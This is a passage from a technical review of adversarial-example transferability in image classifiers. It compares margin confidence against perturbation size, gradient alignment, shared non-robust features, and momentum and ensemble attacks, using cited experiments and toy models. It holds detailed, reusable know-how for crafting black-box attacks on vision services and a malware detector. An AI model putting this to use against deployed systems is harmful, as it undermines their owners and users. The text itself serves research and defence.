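Larger changes can increase transfer even in attacks that don't use κ. Szegedy and colleagues increased transfer by stretching their MNIST changes, and Su and colleagues found that I-FGSM transferred better as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3. Confidence on the source model probably rose in both cases too, so these experiments, like the κ experiments, don't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the size of the change.

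Mao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that examples with larger perturbations transfer more often. Across their settings, the correlation with the misclassification rate was more than 0.8 for average L2 distance and at most 0.41 for L∞ distance. Attacks that minimise the perturbation did worst. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 had a misclassification rate about 12 percentage points below that of FGSM.

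They then ran an experiment that used no gradients. They changed every colour value in a photograph by exactly 0.1, up or down at random, and drew new random patterns until one fooled the source model or they had tried 1,000. Such a pattern has the largest L2 distance possible for an L∞ distance of 0.1. The table compares the results with the average over all their attacks on ResNet source models.

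| Service | Random ±0.1 patterns | Average of all attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 39.1% | 23.2% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| Amazon | 16.5% | 7.1% |

Random patterns did better than the average attack on all four services. This shows that a large change can cause many errors even when the source model is used only to choose among random patterns. The errors may not have come from transfer in the usual sense, because noise can degrade a photograph until the correct label's score drops below the threshold. Mao and colleagues count that as a misclassification even if the service isn't confident in any wrong label.

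Noise is also far less effective on digits. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiment, random noise of the same average size per pixel caused very few errors, so noise-like damage alone can't explain the high rates in the baseline experiment on MNIST unless the changes there were much larger.

Chen and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of examples that are similar in size but differ in confidence. The figures here are for each digit's easiest target class. When I-FGSM used the smallest ε that worked, its examples had an average L2 distance of 2.45, and 14.7% of them transferred. With κ = 20, 92.9% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's examples transferred, and those that did had an average L2 distance of 2.67. The I-FGSM examples had a larger L1 distance, at 49.8 against 29.7. Chen and colleagues give no margins for I-FGSM, but an attack that uses the smallest successful ε should end up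 just past the boundary. If L2 or L1 distance alone determined transfer, the two transfer rates should have been much closer.

This comparison is not conclusive, because the perturbations were not the same size by every measure. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.15 for I-FGSM and 0.64 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the result could be explained by a few very large changes fooling the target model. The weak correlation that Mao and colleagues found for L∞ distance counts against this explanation, but it comes from photographs and commercial services, and changes of 0.64 are far outside the range they studied.

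The table for the two attacks at matched κ also includes two pairs of results at similar L2 distances, and in both the attack with the higher margin transferred 13 to 14 percentage points more often. Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 20 transferred 44.4% of the time, and those that transferred had an average L2 distance of 3.32. For elastic-net examples at κ = 25, the rate was 58.0% and the distance 3.45. At κ = 25 for Carlini-Wagner and κ = 30 for elastic-net, the rates were 62.9% and 76.3%, and the distances 3.84 and 3.91.

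The difference is smaller when κ is held constant instead. At κ = 20, the Carlini-Wagner examples were about 11% larger than the elastic-net ones, and their transfer rate was 7 percentage points higher. At κ = 30, they were 6% larger and their transfer rate was only 2 points higher. On these figures, both confidence and size contribute to transfer, and confidence appears to contribute more.

The figures are only suggestive, however. The distances cover only the examples that transferred, which are not typical. At κ = 0, the eleven or so Carlini-Wagner examples that transferred had an average L2 distance of 1.03, about half the average for all examples. The digits with the easiest target classes transfer first and need the smallest changes. The two attacks also distribute their changes differently over the pixels, and all the results come from a single pair of networks.

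Current benchmarks do not settle the question. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a vision transformer as a target, which none of the κ experiments above did, but it compares different attack methods on a fixed budget and does not vary the confidence of one attack. A method may do well in this comparison because it produces larger margins or because it finds changes that transfer better at the same margin.

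### Separating confidence from size

An experiment could separate the effect of the margin from that of perturbation size by varying the margin while holding every measure of size constant. Fixing ε is not enough, because an iterative attack under an L∞ budget can change many pixels by less than the limit, so two examples with the same ε can have quite different L2 distances. An attack with a higher confidence setting might use more of the same budget.

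One solution is to change every pixel by exactly ε, as FGSM does, and vary only which pixels go up and which go down. All such examples have the same L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances from the original. The experimenter starts with the pattern that FGSM produces on the source model and reverses the change to a randomly chosen share of the pixels. The more changes are reversed, the less the pattern pushes the source model towards a wrong answer.

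In the earlier example of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with 784 pixels, an FGSM change of ε = 0.25 moved the score by 19.6. Reversing the change at a random quarter of the pixels halves this effect on average, because the reversed quarter cancels the effect of another quarter.

| Share of pixels reversed | Shift in score at ε = 0.25 | Shift in score at ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6 | 39.2 |
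| A quarter | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Half | 0 | 0 |

Within each column, the size of the change is constant and the confidence varies. The two cells with the value 19.6, one at each ε, have equal confidence, although one change is twice as large as the other. Reversing half of the pixels turns the pattern into random noise, so the bottom row measures how many errors noise of that size causes by itself.

A neural network is not exactly linear, so the experimenter would need to measure each finished example's margin on the source model and group the examples by margin. FGSM also often fails on deep networks. An iterative attack could provide a stronger starting pattern, with each pixel's final change set to +ε or −ε according to its sign. To reach higher margins, the attack could use the logit loss or Weng and colleagues' temperature scaling.

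Pixels that are already fully black or white need separate treatment, because they can change in only one direction. Most of an MNIST image is black, so clipping would make the perturbations unequal in size again. Photographs have fewer such pixels, and the experimenter could leave those unchanged in every version.

Transfer rates should be measured on the same images, those whose adversarial examples reach the required margin on the source model in every setting compared. Otherwise, the high-confidence settings would include only the images that are easiest to attack. Testing several target models from different families would show whether the answer depends on how similar the target is to the source.

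If confidence causes the gain, the transfer rate should fall steadily down each column, and the two cells with equal confidence should have similar rates. If perturbation size causes it, the rates should stay nearly constant down each column and rise from ε = 0.25 to ε = 0.5, even in the bottom row. Both may contribute, in which case the grid would show how much each matters for a given pair of models.

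## Why would confidence on one model carry over to another?

The usual answer is a margin argument. Two models trained on similar data learn similar decision boundaries, slightly shifted from each other. An adversarial example that barely crosses the source model's boundary may therefore still be on the correct side of the target's, while one that goes far past the source's boundary has probably crossed both.

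### Overshooting the boundary

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap between different models' boundaries on MNIST. They started at each test digit, moved in a straight line in steps of L2 length 0.05, and recorded where each model changed its label. A small neural network's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the direction of a one-step attack on it, and a second network's boundary differed by 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was trained on adversarial examples. A change of about 2.3 would therefore reach even the adversarially trained network's boundary on average, and the attacks had a length of 5.

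The gaps were much larger when the source model was a support vector machine (a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points). The measurements show that overshooting the boundary by a small distance should be enough for many digits, but because they concern distance and not confidence, they don't show how much margin that distance corresponds to.

A toy model puts the argument in terms of confidence. Its numbers are purely illustrative:

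target margin = a · κ − 3 + noise

The slope a is the amount by which the target margin rises when the source margin rises by 1. It represents how much the two models share the direction of attack. The noise represents differences between images and is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. An example transfers if its target margin is positive. At κ = 0, the target margin is −3 on average, so an example transfers only if its noise is greater than 3.

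| κ | Transfer rate, a = 0.5 | Transfer rate, a = 0.2 | Transfer rate, a = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 69% | 40% | 27% |
| 20 | 96% | 60% | 31% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 89% | 40% |

With a = 0.5, the rate rises steeply and then levels off, much like the measured curves for digits. With a = 0.05, raising κ to 40 adds only 17 percentage points. If a were zero, extra confidence would not raise the rate at all. The margin argument therefore depends on the slope, which may be shallow even when the boundaries are similar near the original images.

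### How much of the source's gain reaches the target?

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula that shows what determines the slope. Let ĝ be the gradient of the source model's loss at the original image x, and g the gradient of the target model's loss there. If the perturbation δ is small, or the target's loss is close to linear, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

The attacker doesn't know g and chooses δ to raise the source's loss instead. Under the same approximation, the best perturbation of L2 length ε points along the source's gradient, so δ = ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖. Putting this into the first formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

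Δℓ = ε · (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would follow g and raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the fraction of that increase that a transfer attack achieves. With ε = 2, ‖g‖ = 4 and cos θ = 0.5, the transfer attack raises the loss by 4 and the white-box attack by 8. Under an L∞ budget, FGSM gives the best perturbation, and the measure of alignment changes slightly.

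The slope of the toy model follows from this, because their two-class loss is itself a margin. Suppose the source initially favours the correct class by m̂ and the target favours it by m. To reach a margin of κ on the source, the attacker needs ε = (κ + m̂)/‖ĝ‖. The target margin is then

a · (κ + m̂) − m, where a = (‖g‖/‖ĝ‖) · cos θ

If both models start with a lead of 6, their gradients are equally long and cos θ is 0.5, the target margin is 0.5κ − 3, as in the toy model without noise. Poor alignment reduces transfer more than the table shows, because it also lowers the target margin at κ = 0. With cos θ = 0.05, the margin is 0.05κ − 5.7, and with the same noise as before, the transfer rate is 8% at κ = 0 and 18% at κ = 40.

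In this linear picture, raising κ is equivalent to raising ε for an attack that follows the gradient exactly. If the perturbation doesn't yet follow ĝ exactly, the attacker can gain confidence at a fixed size by aligning it better. If the part of the perturbation not along ĝ is random relative to the target, the gain on the target grows in the same proportion on average. The formula therefore implies that higher confidence should help transfer even at a fixed size, as long as cos θ is positive.

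It also implies that confidence is a poor way to compare source models, because a longer ĝ increases the source's margin at a fixed ε without changing Δℓ.

Demontis and colleagues take two measures from the formula. The size of the target's input gradient, ‖g‖, determines how much any attack can raise the target's loss, and gradient alignment, cos θ, determines how much of that increase a transfer attack achieves. They add a third measure, the variance of the loss landscape, which the linear approximation leaves out. To estimate it, they train source models on different samples of the same kind of data and compute how much the loss at a given attack point varies between them. If it varies a lot, the attack may be climbing a peak that exists in only one source model. Gradient size and variance can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm, but alignment can be used to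 rank source models of different kinds.

### Tests on digits and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues ran their digit experiments on the 8s and 9s in MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the target on 5,900 images and the source on a different 5,900, then altered 1,000 test images within L2 limits of up to 5, without querying the target. They trained a simple and a complex version of each of six learning algorithms, including support vector machines, logistic regression and neural networks. The simple versions were about as accurate as the complex ones, and most had stronger regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions.

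The simple versions had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool in white-box attacks. They also produced examples that transferred better on average when used as source models, even when the models were trained on only a fifth of the source data. Both differences were statistically significant for every algorithm tested. Demontis and colleagues explain that simple models learn smoother and more stable functions, which approximate an unknown target better. A complex model's loss has many local peaks close to the original image, and the attack can stop at a peak that other models lack.

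Gradient alignment also affected transfer as the formula implies. When the cosine between two models' gradients was higher, the source's perturbation was more like the one a white-box attack on the target would have produced, and the transfer attack came closer to the white-box error rate.

Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were an exception to the framework because they have no gradients, so they served only as targets. Small changes fooled them easily. For example, one tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such a target can change its prediction even when the adversarial example doesn't have a large margin on the source model.

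The malware experiments used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app was represented as a list of 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, since removing one might break the app. The main findings were the same as for digits, except that random forests resisted the attacks much better, because changing only a few features seldom affects every tree.

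These results don't fit well with a simple rule that more confidence means more transfer. Examples from simple source models transferred better, even though they should have lower raw margins, because a simple model has a smaller gradient and so its loss rises less at a given ε. Demontis and colleagues did not report margins, so this is an inference from the gradient sizes, but it agrees with the formula, in which the size of the source's own gradient cancels out.

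The experiments used only maximum-confidence attacks, so they did not test whether confidence helps. They compared budgets, source models and amounts of training data, but never two levels of confidence from the same source at the same budget. Raising ε from 1 to 5 increases both the size of the change and the confidence, as raising κ does, so comparing budgets does not isolate the effect of confidence. The experiments are good evidence that alignment matters, but they neither support nor weaken the claim about confidence.

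### How far does the straight line hold?

The derivation holds only if the loss is roughly linear between the original image and the adversarial one. There is some evidence for this. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line between the two images, with a correlation coefficient above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

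That is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.9 still allows a noticeable bend. A parabola that starts flat has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line over the same stretch, even though its slope rises from zero to twice the average. The measurement also covers only the model under attack, and transfer depends on the other model's loss along the same line. And since Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 for their main attacks, the lines probably ended just past the boundary, while high-confidence examples go well beyond it.

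Tramèr and colleagues looked directly for curvature in the loss of an MNIST network with smooth tanh units. The second derivatives were small, and an attack that took them into account moved in almost the same direction as the gradient. This supports the linear approximation near the original digits. Demontis and colleagues expect the approximation to hold over larger distances if regularisation has kept the model's curvature low, which would be another advantage of simple source models.

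If the target's loss does bend, the slope a is not constant. It may start at 0.5 near the original image and fall as the attack continues, because the perturbation increasingly fits peculiarities of the source model. The margin argument then holds at low κ and gradually fails as κ rises.

### What do the theoretical bounds guarantee?

*TRS* (2021) replaces the linear approximation with a limit β on how fast each model's gradient can change, and proves a lower bound on the transfer rate of a targeted attack. With F as the source and G as the target, the rate is at least

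(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S)

Here α is an upper limit on the share of attacks that fail on the source model, and η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on ordinary images. S is the smallest cosine between the two loss gradients over all inputs and labels. A larger S raises the bound, consistent with the role of alignment in the linear formula.

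Confidence affects the bound through c_F:

c_F = max over x of [min over y of ℓ_F(x′, y) − ℓ_F(x, t) + βε²/2]/‖∇ℓ_F(x, t)‖

For a successful attack, the first term in the square brackets is the source's loss on the target class t at the adversarial example x′. More confidence lowers this loss, which lowers c_F and raises the guaranteed transfer rate. But with cross-entropy and two classes, the loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Almost all of the improvement in the guarantee therefore comes from the first few units of margin, and raising κ from 20 to 40 adds almost nothing.

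The bound is also weak. Suppose the attack always succeeds on the source and c_G is small compared with ε, as the discussion in *TRS* assumes. The last term then subtracts about √(2 − 2S), which reaches 1 when S falls to 0.5. If the cosine between the two gradients is below 0.5 at even one input, the bound guarantees nothing, and independently trained deep networks very probably have such inputs. The transfer rate can still be high in that case, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

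*TRS* also shows that gradient alignment at the original image doesn't fully determine transfer. Two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have boundaries very close together, if the gradients change direction fast enough. Perpendicular gradients keep transfer low only when both models are also smooth. The corresponding upper bound holds only for small perturbation budgets. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates it with separate smoothness and gradient limits for the source and target models, which is more realistic because the two can differ a lot.

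*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) later used a lower bound of this kind to study how to choose a source model. It requires an acceptable probability of fooling the source and focuses on smoothness and gradient similarity. That probability depends only on whether the source misclassifies each example, so an example with a margin of 1 counts as much as one with a margin of 40.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a bound that comes closer to the margin argument. The attacker's expected loss on unseen targets is at most a sum whose main terms are the worst loss on the source models within a small distance ρ of the example and the discrepancy between source and target models. A large margin helps the attacker keep the first term small. If the source's margin changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, an example with a margin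 of 8 stays misclassified everywhere within a distance of 2. An equally confident example on a steep, narrow peak loses its margin over a much shorter distance. Neither confidence nor flatness reduces the discrepancy between the models.

### Shared directions of attack

The formula and the bounds assume similar gradients, but they don't explain why independently trained models would have them. One possible reason is that adversarial examples fill large regions, and that the regions of different models overlap. Tramèr and colleagues measured this by looking for mutually perpendicular perturbations that fool a model. On a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 such directions per digit, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. A random mixture of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was smaller for two convolutional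 networks, where only about 2 of the 15 directions found on the first transferred to the second.

These perturbations had an L2 length of 5, about the same as those Chen and colleagues measured for the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 40. The regions may be much narrower near the boundary.

The search relies on the fact that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. Suppose that following the gradient with the full budget raises the loss by 20, and that a rise of 4 is enough to change the label. Each usable direction then needs a cosine of at least 0.2, and 25 of them fit. If the attacker wants a rise of 8, the cosine must be at least 0.4 and only 6 fit. At a rise of 20, only the gradient itself is left. Demanding more confidence at a fixed budget therefore leaves fewer directions, and it helps transfer only if those directions also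 fool the target. Tramèr and colleagues did not compare how well directions transferred at different levels of confidence.

Some directions that mislead several models can be found from the data alone. In a task with only 3s and 7s, Tramèr and colleagues used no source model and shifted every digit by an L2 distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy dropped from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. A model that separates the two classes well will usually respond to the difference between their averages, so moving an image far in this direction should push many models towards the wrong class.

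They then built a case where transfer fails. They altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model, which can multiply pixel values together, uses it heavily. Before the alteration, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. For these two models the slope a is close to zero, so the linear model would misclassify a higher-confidence example more strongly, but the example would be little more likely to fool the quadratic model.

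### Shared features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general reason for the overlap. They argue that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label. A small perturbation can reverse some of these patterns, and they call those non-robust features. Training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a classifier from using them, so models trained on similar data learn many of the same ones.

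To test this, they altered each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes that also applied to ordinary images.

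In a more direct test of transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made the relabelled images with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five data points can't establish a precise relation, but shared features would produce this pattern.

In this account, an attack raises the source margin by changing many features at once, and the target responds only to those it also uses. If half of the rise comes from shared features, and the target gives them the same weight, then a = 0.5. More confidence helps as long as the attack changes more shared features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't rely on such features. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one model but don't transfer, and found that a network can't learn to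 classify from them. Such a perturbation can have a large margin on its source and still fail to transfer.

The distinction between features that a small perturbation can reverse and those it can't may be less sharp than this suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, targeting those patterns should make an attack transfer more widely.

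*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) provides evidence for this. The study used ResNet-50 source models adversarially trained against very small L2 perturbations to make targeted examples with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of these examples that the target model assigned to the target class. CLIP classifies images by matching them to text descriptions.

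| Training radius of the source | Loss used by the attack | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | Cross-entropy | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | Logit | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | Logit | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| 1 | Logit | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

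The logit loss keeps increasing the margin after cross-entropy has stalled, so its examples should be more confident. When Springer and colleagues used an ordinary source model, these examples transferred four to five times as often, depending on the target, as cross-entropy examples with the same L∞ budget. This is some of the better evidence from photographs that confidence affects transfer, but the study did not report margins, and equal L∞ budgets don't ensure equal L2 distances.

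The choice of source mattered even more for the targets that differ most from it. Against ViT, attacks using the logit loss succeeded 3.9% of the time with an ordinary source and 33.4% with a slightly robust one. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary network they tested, whereas ordinary networks share far fewer features with each other. If the source is too robust, it doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, and transfer declines. In the toy model, slight robustness increases the slope, and the logit loss then moves the example further along it. With the most robust source in the table, the logit loss did worse than cross-entropy on VGG-16, so the extra margin doesn't always carry over.

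*Defense That Attacks* (2025) similarly describes ordinary models as tending to rely on small regions of an image, which makes perturbations specific to the model they were made on. Adversarially trained models rely on broader patterns, and their perturbations transfer more widely. However, examples transfer well between closely related ordinary models, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, because the two extract very similar features.

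### Shared geometry

Neural networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions that represent different features then can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also affects others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that adversarial attacks exploit this interference.

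Researchers trained small networks on a synthetic task in which the network had to compress information about many classes into a narrow layer. They could calculate the best perturbation for these networks exactly, and PGD found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. They also proved that if one network's internal arrangement is a rotation or reflection of another's, both have the same optimal attack directions.

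Correlations in the training data determined how similarly networks with different random starting points arranged their features. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements differed, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. A correlation pattern that linked all the classes forced the networks into almost identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

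This implies that confidence carries over almost completely between networks with the same arrangement. Between networks with different arrangements, the theory allows more confident examples to transfer less often, because changes that reinforce each other in the source can cancel out in the target or push it back towards the correct class. Stevinson and colleagues did not vary confidence, and their transfer rates come from the synthetic networks. In vision transformers, they found that the arrangement of classes was similar across random starting points and predicted the structure of attacks, most strongly when they inserted a very narrow layer. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, so it may be a minor factor in some networks.

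*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) draws a related distinction between attacks that change a model's input and attacks that change its internal representation directly. Changes to the input can transfer, but changes to the representation didn't transfer between language models, even when they succeeded completely against the model under attack. Between models that process both images and text, they transferred only if the models' internal geometries were sufficiently aligned. High confidence on the source model isn't enough to make these changes transfer, because they are expressed in coordinates specific to that model.

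The slope may also depend on the attack, so an estimate from one attack may be wrong for another, even with the same pair of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares attacks on systems that recognise AI-generated or manipulated images. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether the source and target shared an underlying network, while for a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack it depended more on shared pretraining and training data. This suggests that different attacks exploit different similarities between models, though the experiments did not measure gradients or representations directly.

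An attacker in the strictest black-box setting can't measure the slope, but a defender can estimate how similar a candidate source is to the target. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) suggest using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Because finding every overlapping region of adversarial examples is infeasible, they recommend testing a system with at least one source above roughly 0.55 and one below roughly 0.35. Their framework builds on the subspaces of Tramèr and colleagues and the three factors of Demontis and colleagues, but it doesn't include the confidence of the attack. If the margin argument is right, a test that used barely successful examples from a dissimilar source would underestimate the risk, both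 because the examples are weak and because the source is dissimilar.

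## When does more confidence on the source model fail to help?

More confidence fails to help when it comes from quirks of the source model that the target model doesn't share. In the best-known ImageNet experiments, multi-step attacks fooled the source far more reliably than one-step FGSM but usually transferred less often. For attacks that aim at a chosen label, however, long runs that keep raising that label's logit have greatly improved transfer.

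### One step or many?

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared three attacks on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The first was FGSM, and the second was the basic iterative method, also called I-FGSM, which took 20 steps of one grey level each. The third used the same number and size of steps, but moved towards the class to which the source assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the results for a source that was Inception v3, a convolutional network, and a target that was a second Inception v3 trained from a different random initialisation.

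| Attack | Error rate of the source | Transfer rate, successful examples only | Error rate of the target, all examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rate is measured only on images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The attack that fooled its source model most often had the lowest transfer rate. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that attacks that fool the source more often might transfer less often, perhaps because iterative attacks overfit to one network's parameters, but they did not investigate further.

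This way of counting favours FGSM because it fools the source on fewer images, probably the easier ones. In the last column, which includes every example, FGSM and the basic iterative method are almost equal. That column also includes the roughly 22% of images that the target misclassifies without any attack, so the least-likely-class attack added only about 10 percentage points of error, and the other two added about 30 each.

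The least-likely-class attack was also at a disadvantage because it aimed for one unlikely label, even though any wrong label counted as a success. If the photograph shows a dog and the least likely class is "teapot", the attack has to add evidence for a teapot, while FGSM only has to weaken the evidence for a dog. The least-likely-class attack's low transfer rate is therefore due to its harder goal as well as the number of steps.

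In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues avoided the problem of existing errors by using 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, and they counted every example. Their budget was also 16, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. These are their untargeted success rates with Inception v3 as the source:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
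| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

FGSM transferred more often than plain I-FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings of these four networks. Transfer gradually fell as Dong and colleagues increased the number of I-FGSM steps on Inception v3 from one to ten.

Neither study reported margins or final losses. A success rate of 100% means that every margin on the source is above zero, but the margins could all be 0.5 or all be 50. I-FGSM's examples were very probably more confident than FGSM's, since I-FGSM keeps raising the source's loss and more than a quarter of the FGSM examples had not crossed the boundary. The results are therefore good evidence against ranking different attacks by their confidence on the source, but weaker evidence about what happens when a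 single attack becomes more confident.

The attacks also differed in how much they changed the images. Ten-step I-FGSM moves a pixel by 1.6 grey levels at a time, so a pixel that goes up eight times and down twice ends 9.6 levels from where it started, while FGSM moves it by the full 16. I-FGSM's smaller changes could explain part of the fall in transfer.

Dong and colleagues also ran versions of the attacks with an L2 budget. Between ordinary networks, iterating no longer reduced transfer overall, as the iterative attack beat the one-step attack in six of the twelve pairings and lost in the other six. Against three adversarially trained networks, the one-step attack did better with every source model.

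### How an attack overfits its source

An adversarial example can overfit to its source model, much as a model overfits to its training data when it learns patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

The first gradient, computed at the original image, points partly in directions that many networks share and partly in directions specific to the source. After one step, the attacker computes a new gradient at the altered image. This gradient depends on the exact shape of the source's loss around that point, where other networks may behave differently. The attack follows whichever direction raises the source's loss fastest, even if that direction is specific to the source.

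Under a fixed perturbation budget, these gains can displace one another. If the first step brightens a pixel because that misleads many networks, and the seventh step darkens it again to exploit a quirk of the source model, the perturbation loses the effect that many networks shared. The loss on the source model keeps rising, while the loss on the target model may fall.

For example, suppose both networks start with a lead of 5 for the correct class. A one-step attack gains 6 from shared directions and 2 from quirks of the source, so the wrong class wins by 3 on the source and by 1 on the target. A ten-step attack gains only 4 from shared directions but 10 from quirks. The margin for the wrong class is now 9 on the source and −1 on the target, so the more confident example fails to transfer.

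Dong and colleagues describe the quirks as exceptional regions close to the photograph, where one network's decision differs from that of others. Iterative attacks easily get trapped in these regions. By contrast, FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear over the whole perturbation budget, and may not fool even the source model when it isn't.

### Momentum

Momentum makes the attack less responsive to any single gradient. The attack keeps a running total g, adds the new gradient to it at each step, and moves in the direction given by the signs of the total:

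gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, and μ controls how much of the previous total remains. The method is plain I-FGSM when μ = 0 and adds up all the gradients so far when μ = 1. In a search from 0 to 2, μ = 1 gave about the best transfer. Dividing by the L1 norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

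Suppose one pixel's rescaled gradients over four steps are +3, −1, +2 and −1, in arbitrary units. Plain I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel moves up every time. With a budget of 16, it ends 16 levels brighter.

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer rate to all three networks in the table, while the success rate on the source model stayed at 100%. Transfer rates also stayed high as the number of steps increased to ten. Dong and colleagues found that momentum increased the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which fits their explanation that a steadier direction helps the attack escape exceptional regions.

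But the single-pixel example also shows another possible cause. Dong and colleagues point out that steadier steps give the perturbation a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. Their L2 experiments, in which momentum raised transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 from 39.9% to 67.6%, don't rule this out. Each of the ten steps used a tenth of the budget, so the perturbation could reach the limit only if they all pointed the same way. Momentum therefore probably produced larger perturbations there too.

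### Attacking several sources at once

An attacker can also make overfitting less likely by using more source models. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that an example which fools every model in a group is more likely to fool another one. Dong's team combined this approach with momentum and won both attack tracks of the competition, which Google Brain organised in 2017.

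Their method averages the logits of K models,

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x),

with weights that add up to 1. It then applies softmax and cross-entropy to the average and follows the gradient as usual. Averaging the models' probabilities or their losses worked less well. A likely reason is that a model that is still confidently right contributes almost no gradient in those versions, although it is the model that the attack most needs to change. Averaging the logits first avoids this, because all the models then share a single softmax.

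In the next experiment, Dong and colleagues attacked three of their four ordinary networks together and tested the examples on the fourth.

| Held-out target | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Plain I-FGSM now beat FGSM on every target, by between 8 and 26 percentage points. This reversal is some of the best evidence for overfitting. If iterative attacks transferred poorly only because they make smaller changes, adding source models should not have put them ahead. Exploiting a quirk of one network brings little gain when the attack is averaged over three sources, so the extra steps go further in directions that the networks share.

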